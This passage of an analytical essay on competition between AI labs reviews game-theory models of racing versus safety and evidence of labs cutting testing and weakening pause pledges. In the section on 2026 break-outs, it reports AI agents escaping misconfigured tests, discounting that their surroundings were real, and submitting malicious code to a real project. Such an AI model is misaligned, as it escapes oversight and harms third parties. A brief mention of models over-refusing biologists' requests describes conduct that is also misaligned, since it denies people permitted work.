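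Real companies choose repeatedly, so they can punish a rival that starts racing. Abraham and colleagues also consider a game with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive in any round and end the game. Both players are careful until one races, and from then on both race. Suppose that, in addition to the payoffs in the first table, each player earns 1 less per round once both are racing. The threat of losing this income, and of a more dangerous AGI, keeps both careful as long as the chance of AGI arriving in the coming round is below about 64%. Above that, the game is likely to end too soon for the threat of punishment to deter racing. Restraint is therefore hardest to maintain when AGI seems close. It also depends on each side being able to tell when the other has started racing.

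Players may also have worse options than racing. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China and finds that the dominant outcome is mutual sabotage, although cooperation would bring the highest economic growth.

### Choosing how much safety to give up

In the best-known model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), each team has a random capability between 0 and μ. The team then picks any safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AGI first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

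Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the hostility between teams. A team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.1, both know this, and e is 1, so a team gets nothing if it loses. The weaker team would give up every precaution to win and score 1.1. To stay ahead, the stronger team must lower its safety level to 0.4. It wins, but with a 60% chance of disaster.

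With e at 0.5, the stronger team can keep its safety level at 0.8. The weaker team could still win by cutting its own safety below 0.4, but its AI would then have less than a 40% chance of working. Letting the stronger team win is worth 0.4 to the weaker team (an 80% chance of success, valued at 0.5), so the weaker team has no reason to cut. The chance of disaster is now 20%. In general, the leader's safety level is the capability gap divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

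Armstrong and colleagues compare this case with two others, in which teams know only their own capability or know nobody's. A team that knows nothing must choose its safety level by the odds. With n teams, cutting safety by a small amount raises the chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. The cut also makes disaster more likely in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance at:

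s = μ / (e × n)

If this value is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. With two teams, e = 1 and μ = 2, the value is exactly 1, so there is no disaster. The table applies the model's formulas to this case and three others, all with μ = 2.

| Teams and hostility | Teams know nobody's capability | Teams know only their own | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
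| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Risk rises from left to right in every row, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. In the first row, the leader has to cut safety whenever the gap in capability is less than 1, which happens in three-quarters of races when capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 2. In the other quarter, the leader learns that it is far ahead and can be completely safe, but two teams that knew neither capability would have been completely safe anyway, so knowledge can only increase risk in this row. Teams that know only their own capability fall in between, because only the weak ones take large risks.

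In this model, more hostility between teams increases the danger, and adding teams usually does too. A higher μ reduces the danger because it widens the differences in capability between teams. A team can gain at most 1 point by cutting safety, which is less likely to change who wins when those differences are large.

*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) attributes the danger of teams knowing each other's capabilities to the rule that the highest score always wins. Under that rule, even a tiny lead settles the race, so two teams that know they are close cut safety very deeply. The paper makes the outcome partly random, so that a small lead only slightly improves a team's chance of winning. Teams that find they are close still cut safety, but those that find they are far apart take more care. In less decisive races the second effect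 is larger, so making capabilities public often reduces the risk.

They also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If the losers' systems are dangerous too, the race usually becomes riskier, because weak teams skip more safety precautions and every team relies partly on the others to be safe. This version seems closer to the present situation, in which several labs run powerful systems at once.

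### Racing for a prize worth less than nothing

Armstrong and colleagues assume that AGI is valuable. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, ask whether firms would race even if they expected racing to leave them worse off. Each firm in their model divides its resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of doom. If the same total resources are split among more firms, they put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

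They also find a critical market size above which the expected value to a firm of reaching AGI, after allowing for the danger, turns from positive to negative. Firms race anyway. Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm even if it had stayed out, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

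A made-up example shows how joining a dangerous race can be rational. Suppose a firm's rival is racing, with a 50% chance of a catastrophe in which everyone would lose 100. If the firm stays out, its expected loss is 50. If it joins, the risk rises to 55%, but it has an even chance of winning a prize of 60 if there is no catastrophe. Its expected loss is then 41.5. Joining is better than staying out, although the firm would much prefer that nobody raced.

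The critical size also determines whether extra resources raise or lower the risk. They always bring AGI sooner, but when there are few firms, some of the extra money goes into safety and the risk falls, while in a crowded market the risk rises. A limit on computing power could therefore make a race between two firms slower but more dangerous.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, takes this reasoning further. Two players are already racing, and each must decide whether to deploy AGI now or let the other do so. Let V be the value of AGI, π the chance that it is safe, D the damage to each player if it isn't, I the cost of deploying it, and S the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The two players can expect:

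Leader: (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

Follower: S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The expected damage, (1 − π) × D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a player compares leading with following. A player therefore prefers to lead whenever V exceeds I / ((1 − 2S) × π), however large D is.

Suppose the winner takes everything (S = 0), deployment costs 1, and AGI has a 50% chance of being safe. The table shows how valuable AGI must be to justify deployment on each of three grounds.

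| | Damage of 20 each | Damage of 40 each |
|---|---|---|
| It is better to lead than to follow | 2 | 2 |
| The prize outweighs the leader's own risk | 22 | 42 |
| The prize outweighs the risk to both players | 42 | 82 |

If AGI is worth 10 and the damage is 20, the leader can expect to lose 6 and the follower 10. Each would rather lead than follow, so one deploys the system even though both expect to lose from it. Tan calls the range between the values in the first two rows the "suicide region". Greater danger widens this region because it raises the value in the second row but not the first.

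Fear of disaster can even make a player deploy sooner. Suppose one player thinks its own AI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's only 48%. If a disaster would cause damage of 20, the player would deploy once AGI was worth 1.2, rather than waiting until it was worth 2, to keep its rival from deploying a riskier AI first. This is close to the reasoning behind the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic.

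### Liability and prize-sharing

Tan considers two ways to make the danger affect the decision again. One is a liability that only the leader pays. It appears in the leader's line but not the follower's, so it doesn't cancel out. To make private decisions match what is best for both players, the liability must be 2D, or 40 in the first column, because the leader has to count its rival's losses as well as its own.

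No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, and nobody could collect the money after the worst catastrophes. Tan therefore suggests that developers deposit money before deployment and forfeit it if they deploy without a safety certificate. His formula doesn't quite fit this scheme, since under it the leader pays only if the AI turns out to be unsafe. If developers always forfeit the deposit for an uncertified deployment, a deposit of 20 would be enough in the example, which is still as much as one player would lose in the catastrophe. Smaller deposits would deter some deployments, and Tan thinks liability works best for disasters that a society could survive and put a price on.

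The other way is to share the prize, for example through a "windfall clause", an agreement to give away part of any enormous profits from AGI. At S = 0.5 the winner and loser get equal shares, so neither has a reason to hurry. In the example, the suicide region disappears only when the loser gets about 48% of the prize. So the shares have to be almost equal, and the players must trust each other to share after one of them has won.

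### When slowing down is stable

In Tan's model, waiting achieves nothing because the rival deploys at once. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any moment. Safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety knowledge, the firms face a hazard, which is the chance per unit of time of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. Firms are "pacing" when they let their AI advance only as fast as safety knowledge does.

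A firm's profits grow at a rate α when it advances at top speed, and shrink at a rate β when its rival does. Suppose α is 50% a year, β is 30% and g is 60%. If both firms race, their profits grow by 20% a year. If both pace, everything happens at 60% of that speed and profits grow by 12%. Racing together is therefore worth 8 extra points of growth a year. In the simplest version, where the hazard is the same however far AI is ahead of safety, this gives the lower of two cutoffs:

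(1 − g) × (α − β) = 8% a year

Below this hazard, the extra growth is worth the risk to the firms and they can't keep up a mutual slowdown. The upper cutoff concerns a leader whose rival races no matter what. If the leader slows to the speed of safety, its growth falls by:

(1 − g) × α = 20 percentage points a year

In return, the leader avoids the hazard until the rival catches up. When the hazard is above 20% a year, the exchange is worthwhile even if the leader later resumes racing, so permanent racing by both firms isn't stable. Between the two cutoffs, mutual racing and mutual pacing are both stable, much as in a coordination game.

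These cutoffs are very high. In this example, firms that expected a 2% annual chance of disaster would race, although most people would find that risk intolerable. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm counts only its own lost profits, and they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. Faster safety research also makes pacing easier to sustain because it lowers both cutoffs, even though it makes a race less dangerous.

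Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can hide their progress for a fixed time before deploying it. With a discount rate of 25% a year and a hazard of 12%, their formula implies that mutual pacing can be sustained only if progress stays hidden for less than about 2.7 years. At a hazard of 10%, the limit is about 1.3 years. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build too large a lead before its rival can respond.

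### One lab's restraint and a common rule

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) uses a scenario with three labs to examine how much a common rule binding every lab would slow development. The scenario covers what he calls the takeoff period, from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab decides how much of its computing power to use to make AI more capable. Reaching the end of the period early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize.

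| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four labs racing | 95% (the maximum) | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two labs racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Common rule, with at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Every figure in the row for three racing labs is an input. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the research share of 50%. He then set the strength of the contest so that labs would choose that share. The results describe a scenario and aren't estimates of how dangerous AI is or how fast labs will go.

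Gan's model offers a reason for the gap between 18 and 69 months. He calculates how much danger an extra month must remove before a lab will accept the delay, measuring danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly hazards over the whole period. Labs choosing one speed together would accept a month's delay if it lowered cumulative hazard by 0.25 percentage points, just enough to make up for receiving their profits later. A racing lab would require a reduction of 8.3 points. About 0.5 points of the difference come from each lab counting only its own third of the danger, and 7.5 from its fear of losing the prize.

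The common rule in the last row almost stops capability research. Development still finishes because Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, so after 69 months each lab has nearly 3,000 times as much. He also assumes that safety knowledge builds up over time, with a year of safety research at the normal rate removing about 64% of the hazard at every later stage. Half of that research needs no dedicated computing power. Without this learning, delay would only prolong the exposure to danger, and even labs acting together wouldn't slow down.

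Restraint by one lab lowers the risk much less than the common rule does. If one lab alone cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction under the common rule. A voluntary promise by all three labs would not hold, because each could gain by speeding up again.

In this model, requiring every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, without limiting speed, makes the race faster and lowers the risk only to 54%. Gan therefore doubts that audits like those in the White House Accord of September 2026 would slow the race.

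The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. When Gan starts from a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%, a common rule still lowers it to about 4%, but the benefit shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. His method of fitting the model also fails if the takeoff period is shorter than about 13 months, because no strength of contest then makes labs choose the assumed research share.

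In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, a firm that can convincingly commit to moving more slowly leads its rivals to slow down too, which can leave every firm better off. Gan finds that the rivals' response depends on how the rewards are divided. After a small act of restraint by one of N labs, the rest slow down if the prize is more than N × (N − 2) times what each losing lab keeps, and speed up if it is less. With two labs this threshold is zero, so the rival always slows down. With three labs the prize must be more than three times what a losing lab keeps, and with four more than eight times. Restraint by one firm is therefore more promising when it has only one serious rival.

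Both models suggest why companies might ask for regulation while racing as fast as they can. A rule that binds everyone lets a company slow down without losing its place. Bueno de Mesquita points out that a company may also ask for such a rule out of self-interest.

### Why the models disagree

The sharpest disagreement is about whether greater danger makes players more careful. Tan finds that greater danger has no effect on the decision to deploy. Fudenberg and Koh find that enough danger makes racing unstable. Abraham and colleagues fall in between, since in their model enough danger makes mutual care stable but never makes care the best reply to a rival that races.

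These answers follow from what each model assumes about a player that slows down alone. In Tan's model, slowing down alone can't reduce the danger, because the player's rival deploys an equally risky system at the same moment. Abraham and colleagues assume the same when the rival is racing, but they also allow for a careful rival. Tan attributes the difference to timing, since Abraham and colleagues describe a choice made before a race begins and he describes a race already under way. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down lowers the danger, at least until its rival catches up.

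Which assumption is more realistic depends on how close the competitors are. If three labs are level, one that slows down changes little, because the other two will soon build the same thing. That is close to Tan's case. A lab with a year's lead could wait and spend much of that year making development safer. The short leads of recent years therefore make his pessimism more plausible for a single company. But he also assumes that the rival never waits, and in his formula, safety improves with research time. If both players could agree to wait, the size of the danger would matter again.

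Much of the apparent conflict between the models' findings on openness comes from different definitions of the term. Armstrong and colleagues use it to mean knowing how capable a rival is. Their teams choose a safety level once and can't react to each other, so they can use this information only to judge how hard they have to compete. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, firms can see whether a rival is still holding back and punish it if it isn't, so information helps maintain restraint.

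Gan considers a third kind of openness, in which labs immediately publish everything they learn about making AI more capable. No lab can then get ahead, and in his model they slow to the same pace as under a common rule. He adds that in practice, labs publish late and leave out some research, and what they publish also reaches foreign rivals. His model doesn't account for the fact that a lab that expected to publish everything would have less reason to spend billions on research.

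Even being able to monitor a rival can do harm. In *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can't start again, Fudenberg and Koh find that slow detection can let both firms race until disaster is certain. But with faster detection, each firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. If the firms trust each other only moderately, improving monitoring can at first destroy an agreement to stop early, and only further improvement makes one possible again. Tan expects monitoring to calm the early part of a race but warns that a player that sees its rival about to win may rush out an unsafe system. These results favour monitoring that is fast and covers the labs' internal models, combined with some reward for the loser.

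### What the models leave out

In nearly all of these models, safety only slows a company down. Real companies can also earn money from it. A bank may pay more for an AI agent that reliably follows instructions. A lab known for carelessness may lose customers and staff, and may have to pay damages for ordinary harms long before any catastrophe. Gan leaves customer revenue out of what the labs in his model try to maximise, and Tan treats liability as a remedy to add, although courts can already award damages for some harms.

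Suppose that, in the first payoff table, a careful company earns an extra amount k from customers who value safety. If k is more than 6, care becomes the best reply to a careful rival, and the prisoner's dilemma turns into a coordination game. If k is more than 16, care is the best choice even when the rival races. No shared danger, however large, could achieve that. The reward doesn't cancel out as a shared catastrophe does, because only the careful company receives it. An equal penalty imposed only on companies that race would have the same effect.

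Racing may also be a less effective way to win than the models assume. Abraham and colleagues point out that a small accident could cause a public backlash and delay the company that hurried. Arriving second could be an advantage if the follower can copy the leader's work cheaply, as AI companies have often done.

But customers reward only the safety they can see. They will notice if an agent deletes their files, and may switch suppliers. They are much less likely to notice whether a lab spent three more months checking that its next model won't escape human control. If the check finds nothing, the product looks the same as if the lab had skipped it.

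## What competition has done to safety practice

Labs have cut or delayed safety work several times since 2024. The game-theory models predict this when a rival is close, but a lab might also test less because it has better tools, thinks a model is harmless or has planned badly. The evidence that competition was the cause is strongest when the company gives it as the reason. Employees' accounts are weaker evidence because employees may see only part of a decision. The fact that rivals were releasing models at the time is weaker still.

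### Time for testing

In May 2024 OpenAI squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week. Employees told the Washington Post that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that the launch had been stressful for staff but that it hadn't cut corners. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, which began the day after the launch. It also reported that an analysis after the launch found the model too persuasive by OpenAI's internal standards. OpenAI's published safety report rated the model's persuasion risk as "medium", which was within the company's limit for release. This is one of the clearest links between a rival's timetable and a shortened test, although the evidence depends on unnamed employees.

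A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes that report to eight people. Testers of GPT-4 had six months, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*. Outsource Accelerator quotes a person who tested o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, as saying, "Because there is more demand for it, they want it out faster." The remark is about customers and doesn't mention rivals. Both of the other articles describe a race with competitors, but as background, so competition is only a reasonable inference as a cause of the shorter testing.

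OpenAI answered that automation had made testing more efficient, which is a good answer for some tests. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one of every 10,000 runs. A tester needs about 30,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If each run takes five minutes, a thousand copies of the model can finish them in two and a half hours.

Other tests take time because people have to do them. One person who tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two months. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial of how much its models help with biological work, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that the company has more powerful models by the time they finish. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, warned that the company was skipping tests in which evaluators retrain an advanced model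 for harmful purposes to see how dangerous it could become. These tests require extra work on each model, so a lab in a hurry can easily skip them.

### People and computing power

In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a new team working on the alignment of superintelligence. Fortune reported the following May that the team had never received anything close to that amount. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month and wrote that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Windows Central later cited the report of shortened testing in support of his complaint.

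Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left, told Fortune (2024) that people focused on AGI safety were being "increasingly marginalized". He estimated that about half of them had gone. He blamed this less on rivals than on a turning point in November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman, soon had to take him back, and lost three members who cared about AGI safety. On this account, the people who wanted more caution lost a struggle for control of the company. Commercial pressure may still have mattered, because investors and employees who wanted OpenAI to keep growing helped Altman win, but the explanation doesn't depend on competition from Google or Anthropic.

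Adler did blame the race when he announced his own departure in a post that Fortune (2025) reported. "The faster we race, the less likely that anyone finds one in time," he said of a solution to alignment. He was making a prediction about the whole field, not describing a particular cut at OpenAI.

### Publishing the results

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a model card, the document in which a lab reports a model's abilities and safety tests. Google had promised the White House in 2023 that it would publish such reports for important new models. Tulsee Doshi, who ran the Gemini product, told TechCrunch that Google had tested the model and would publish a card once the model was no longer "experimental". But by the end of March, anyone could use it for free. Google published the card about three weeks after the release, and several experts told TechCrunch that it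 had too little detail to be of much use.

Doshi, a Google official, also said that the company was releasing models faster to keep up with the industry, but she didn't connect that pace to the missing card.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published no model card until August. Hendrycks, who advises xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities, but outsiders couldn't see the results. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for this. They worked for its rivals, although anyone could check that the document was missing. xAI had also missed its own deadline in May for a finished safety framework. It was a late entrant trying to catch up, which is when the models predict the deepest cuts, but I know of no statement from the company that gives this as the reason.

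When a lab publishes its report late, outside researchers can't point out a mistake until many people are already using the model, though the lab may still have run the tests.

### Rules that depend on rivals

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework so that it may relax its own requirements if another lab releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. To do so, it has to confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The first models released under the new version were o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI rated both below the level at which its strictest safeguards apply, so it had no such safeguards to relax.

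The argument for such a clause is sensible in cases of misuse. If criminals can already get help with a cyberattack from one company's model, a second company's refusal protects fewer people. The argument is much weaker for AI that might escape human control, because each such system is a separate danger. If two systems each had an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one would is nearly 10%.

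Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Since 2023, it had presented its Responsible Scaling Policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Most readers took this to mean that Anthropic would pause if it had to. Version 3.0 removed the commitment and turned a demanding security standard, meant to stop governments from stealing a model, into a recommendation for the whole industry. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic kept all the safeguards it already had.

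Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If a careful lab paused and others didn't, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful lab would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the best evidence that competition has weakened a safety rule, because the company says so itself. But Anthropic adds that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it changed the rule because of what it expected competitors to do.

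Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement of the new version (Anthropic, 2026). It had expected to know when a model crossed a danger threshold, and to use that moment to persuade other labs and governments to act. But its models passed the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, and it couldn't show that the risk was high either. Governments were also slower to act than it had hoped. And some of the safeguards it had planned for later models might be impossible for one company to build. A RAND report that the announcement cites describes the highest level of security against theft as "currently not possible".

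That last reason also depends partly on competition. If a lab with no rivals couldn't yet meet a security standard, it could wait until it could. It would lose revenue by waiting, but not its lead.

Williams and Freund describe another flaw in the old policy. Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because it would then have had to add expensive safeguards or stop. The pause had also been conditional for longer than many people realised. The 2023 policy had an exception for an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless rival, and in 2024 Anthropic widened this to cover any developer that was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund already doubted that the company would pause, and they decided after some hesitation that an honest, weaker policy was better than a strong one it wouldn't follow. They still think the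 loss of the pledge matters, because a lab that stopped its own work would have sent a far more convincing warning than one that publishes a worrying report and carries on.

Anthropic still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two cases. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes its lead is significant. If every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own match theirs. Neither promise applies when even one close rival is careless about safety, which is the case that worries most people. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too.

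These conditions could matter soon. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's researchers at a competitive cost or has dramatically accelerated AI progress, and the company has told investors that its models may soon meet the second criterion.

Other labs have weakened their pledges too. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally, and that some had cited competitors. Sabina Nong, who led the evidence collection, told Krishan (*The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, 2026) that Google DeepMind and Meta had abandoned theirs entirely. Anthropic widened its exception in October 2024, OpenAI added a similar clause six months later, and Anthropic then removed its pledge. This sequence looks like a race to the bottom,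 but it doesn't by itself show that one company was responding to another, since all of them faced the same pressures.

### How outsiders score the labs

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, has published the best-known scores. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3 from public documents and a survey that five of the companies completed. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Each expert decided how to weight the indicators within an area. The institute averaged the experts' grades for each area and then averaged the areas. Grades range from F (0 points) to A (4 points). The table compares the totals with those in the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025). "Existential safety" covers plans and research for keeping very advanced AI under control.

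| | July 2025 | July 2026 | Safety frameworks, 2026 | Existential safety, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.66 | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.28 | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.01 | C | D |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.32 | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 | 0.88 | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.87 | D- | F |
| xAI | 1.23 | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 0.47 | F | F |
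| Mistral | – | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the seven companies in both editions scored slightly higher in 2026, even though four of those six had weakened their pause pledges. Scores rose partly because several labs published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in Europe and the United States. The changes are small, and the institute has since added indicators and a reviewer, so I wouldn't read much into a rise of a tenth or two. xAI's score fell by more than the others rose, but the company didn't complete the survey this time, so some of the fall may reflect how little it disclosed.

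The labs with the most capable models also have the best scores, which counts against the idea that a company has to neglect safety to lead. But the leaders are also richer and older, and can afford safety teams that a struggling competitor can't. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Krishan that he wouldn't speculate about which explanation is right.

The averages can also obscure poor grades for existential safety, which makes up only a sixth of the total. Anthropic can get a C+ overall with a D+ for its plans to control very advanced AI. A lab's good marks for transparency would do little to offset the harm if it lost control of such a system.

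Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long called for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral objected that the method penalises open models, whose users add the safeguards they need. The institute admits that it relies heavily on what companies choose to publish and can't verify much of it. A careful company that publishes little will therefore score badly. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion by a different route. It finds that more organisations have adopted responsible AI policies, but that this work isn't keeping pace with deployment.

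### The break-outs of 2026

Several AI agents broke out of safety tests in 2026 and entered real companies' computer systems. The investigations give little evidence that haste was the cause. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which a misconfigured test had connected its models to the internet. It also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Haste probably makes misconfiguration more likely, but neither finding shows that anyone was rushed.

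A similar incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that sells no models. The institute had left internet access on during one of its tests in July, and an Anthropic model submitted malicious code to a real software project. Evidently, people can make this kind of mistake without commercial competition.

### A race that economists could measure

None of these cases can show what a lab would have done without rivals. Economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein got closer to an answer in *Race to the Bottom* (2025) by studying structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish them first.

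These scientists deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when a team collected its data and when the team deposited the finished structure, so Hill and Stein could calculate how long the work took. It also has objective measures of quality, such as how fine the detail is and how well the proposed structure fits the data.

Hill and Stein estimated how important each protein would have seemed, based on information available before anyone had solved its structure. Proteins that looked more important attracted more teams, and those teams finished faster but produced worse structures.

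Important proteins might be harder to work on, which could also explain that pattern. To test this, Hill and Stein looked separately at structural genomics groups, whose funders wanted them to solve many structures and cared less about who published first. If difficulty were the cause, the pattern should have been just as strong in these groups. It was weaker, which suggests that the wish to be first was lowering quality.

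In a related study, *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein found that when two teams in this field raced to publish the same structure, the losing paper still got about 45% of the pair's citations. Scientists they surveyed expected losing to be worse than it was. People may therefore rush even when the real prize for finishing first is modest, as long as they believe it is large.

I think the basic mechanism carries over to AI. In both fields, someone decides when work is good enough to release, and each extra week of checking gives a rival another week to release first. The size of the effect doesn't carry over, though, because AI labs have far more money at stake and there are only a few of them, watching each other closely.

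The differences probably make the problem worse in AI. A biologist who deposits a poor protein structure leaves a public record of its quality, and somebody can later replace it with a better one. Nobody has an equally objective measure of whether a model is safe, so a lab that rushes is harder to catch, and correcting the model after a catastrophe would be too late. However, a poor protein structure does little direct harm to the team that produced it, while an AI company may lose customers when its product misbehaves.

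### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also improve safety through what he calls a "race to the top," in which a leading lab adopts a good practice and the others then come under pressure to follow.

Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks people who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. He sometimes sees a similar effect among customers and journalists. Labs can also copy one another's published safety techniques, and detailed risk reports help the public and governments supervise the industry.

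Recruits may be the best of these channels, because they can judge things that customers never see. A researcher deciding between two labs can ask how much computing power the alignment team gets, and may know people who work there. Excellent AI researchers are scarce, so losing a few over a safety issue hurts a lab. But the evidence for this channel is Amodei's own experience, and he has an obvious interest in people believing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but points out that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise its safety practices, so rivals may get an exaggerated idea of how much those practices matter to recruits.

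Customers have pushed AI companies both toward and away from strict safeguards. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours. Yet Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days. Strict safeguards have been less popular with some scientists. Amodei says that biologists joke about how often Anthropic's models refuse their requests, and that rivals sometimes use these refusals as a selling point.

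#### Frameworks

Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since. Imitation surely played a part, because many of these companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

However, governments were also pressing companies to publish their safety policies. Britain asked leading labs to do so before its AI summit in November 2023, and at a summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to write safety frameworks. Four of the nine companies in the 2026 index still hadn't published a full one, and all four are based outside the United States.

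The frameworks have since influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union that require large developers to publish something similar. This may be the most lasting achievement of the race to the top, because the laws also bind companies that would never have followed Anthropic's example. But it has promoted disclosure more than restraint. The largest labs have now weakened or removed the commitment to pause, which was the part of the frameworks that would have stopped a dangerous project.

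Tegmark told Axios that the race might not have escalated if the companies had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law, and that it is "their fault that we have the race condition in the first place".

#### Releases

Anthropic also says it has given up part of its lead for safety. In an October 2026 reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had hurt the company commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in February but until June gave access only to a few partners who defend computer systems against attack. Mythos could find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, so the delay gave defenders time to fix some of them. Amodei estimated that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

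This is good evidence that a lab can make a real sacrifice while its rivals are close. It is harder to say whether it led others to do the same. OpenAI gave only trusted partners early access to GPT-5.6 in the summer, but *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it did so at the US government's request. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. These cases show what a state can demand, but they are weak evidence about whether labs copy each other voluntarily.

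OpenAI's decision to slow and restrict the release of GPT-6 Astra in September fits the race to the top better, because the company was following its own framework. But the government had just stepped in twice, and OpenAI may have wanted to avoid a third intervention.

In an earlier, less encouraging case, Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly for fear of starting a race, TIME later reported. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the race began anyway. Anthropic's restraint may have delayed the race by a few months, but it also left a competitor to shape it.

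#### Training

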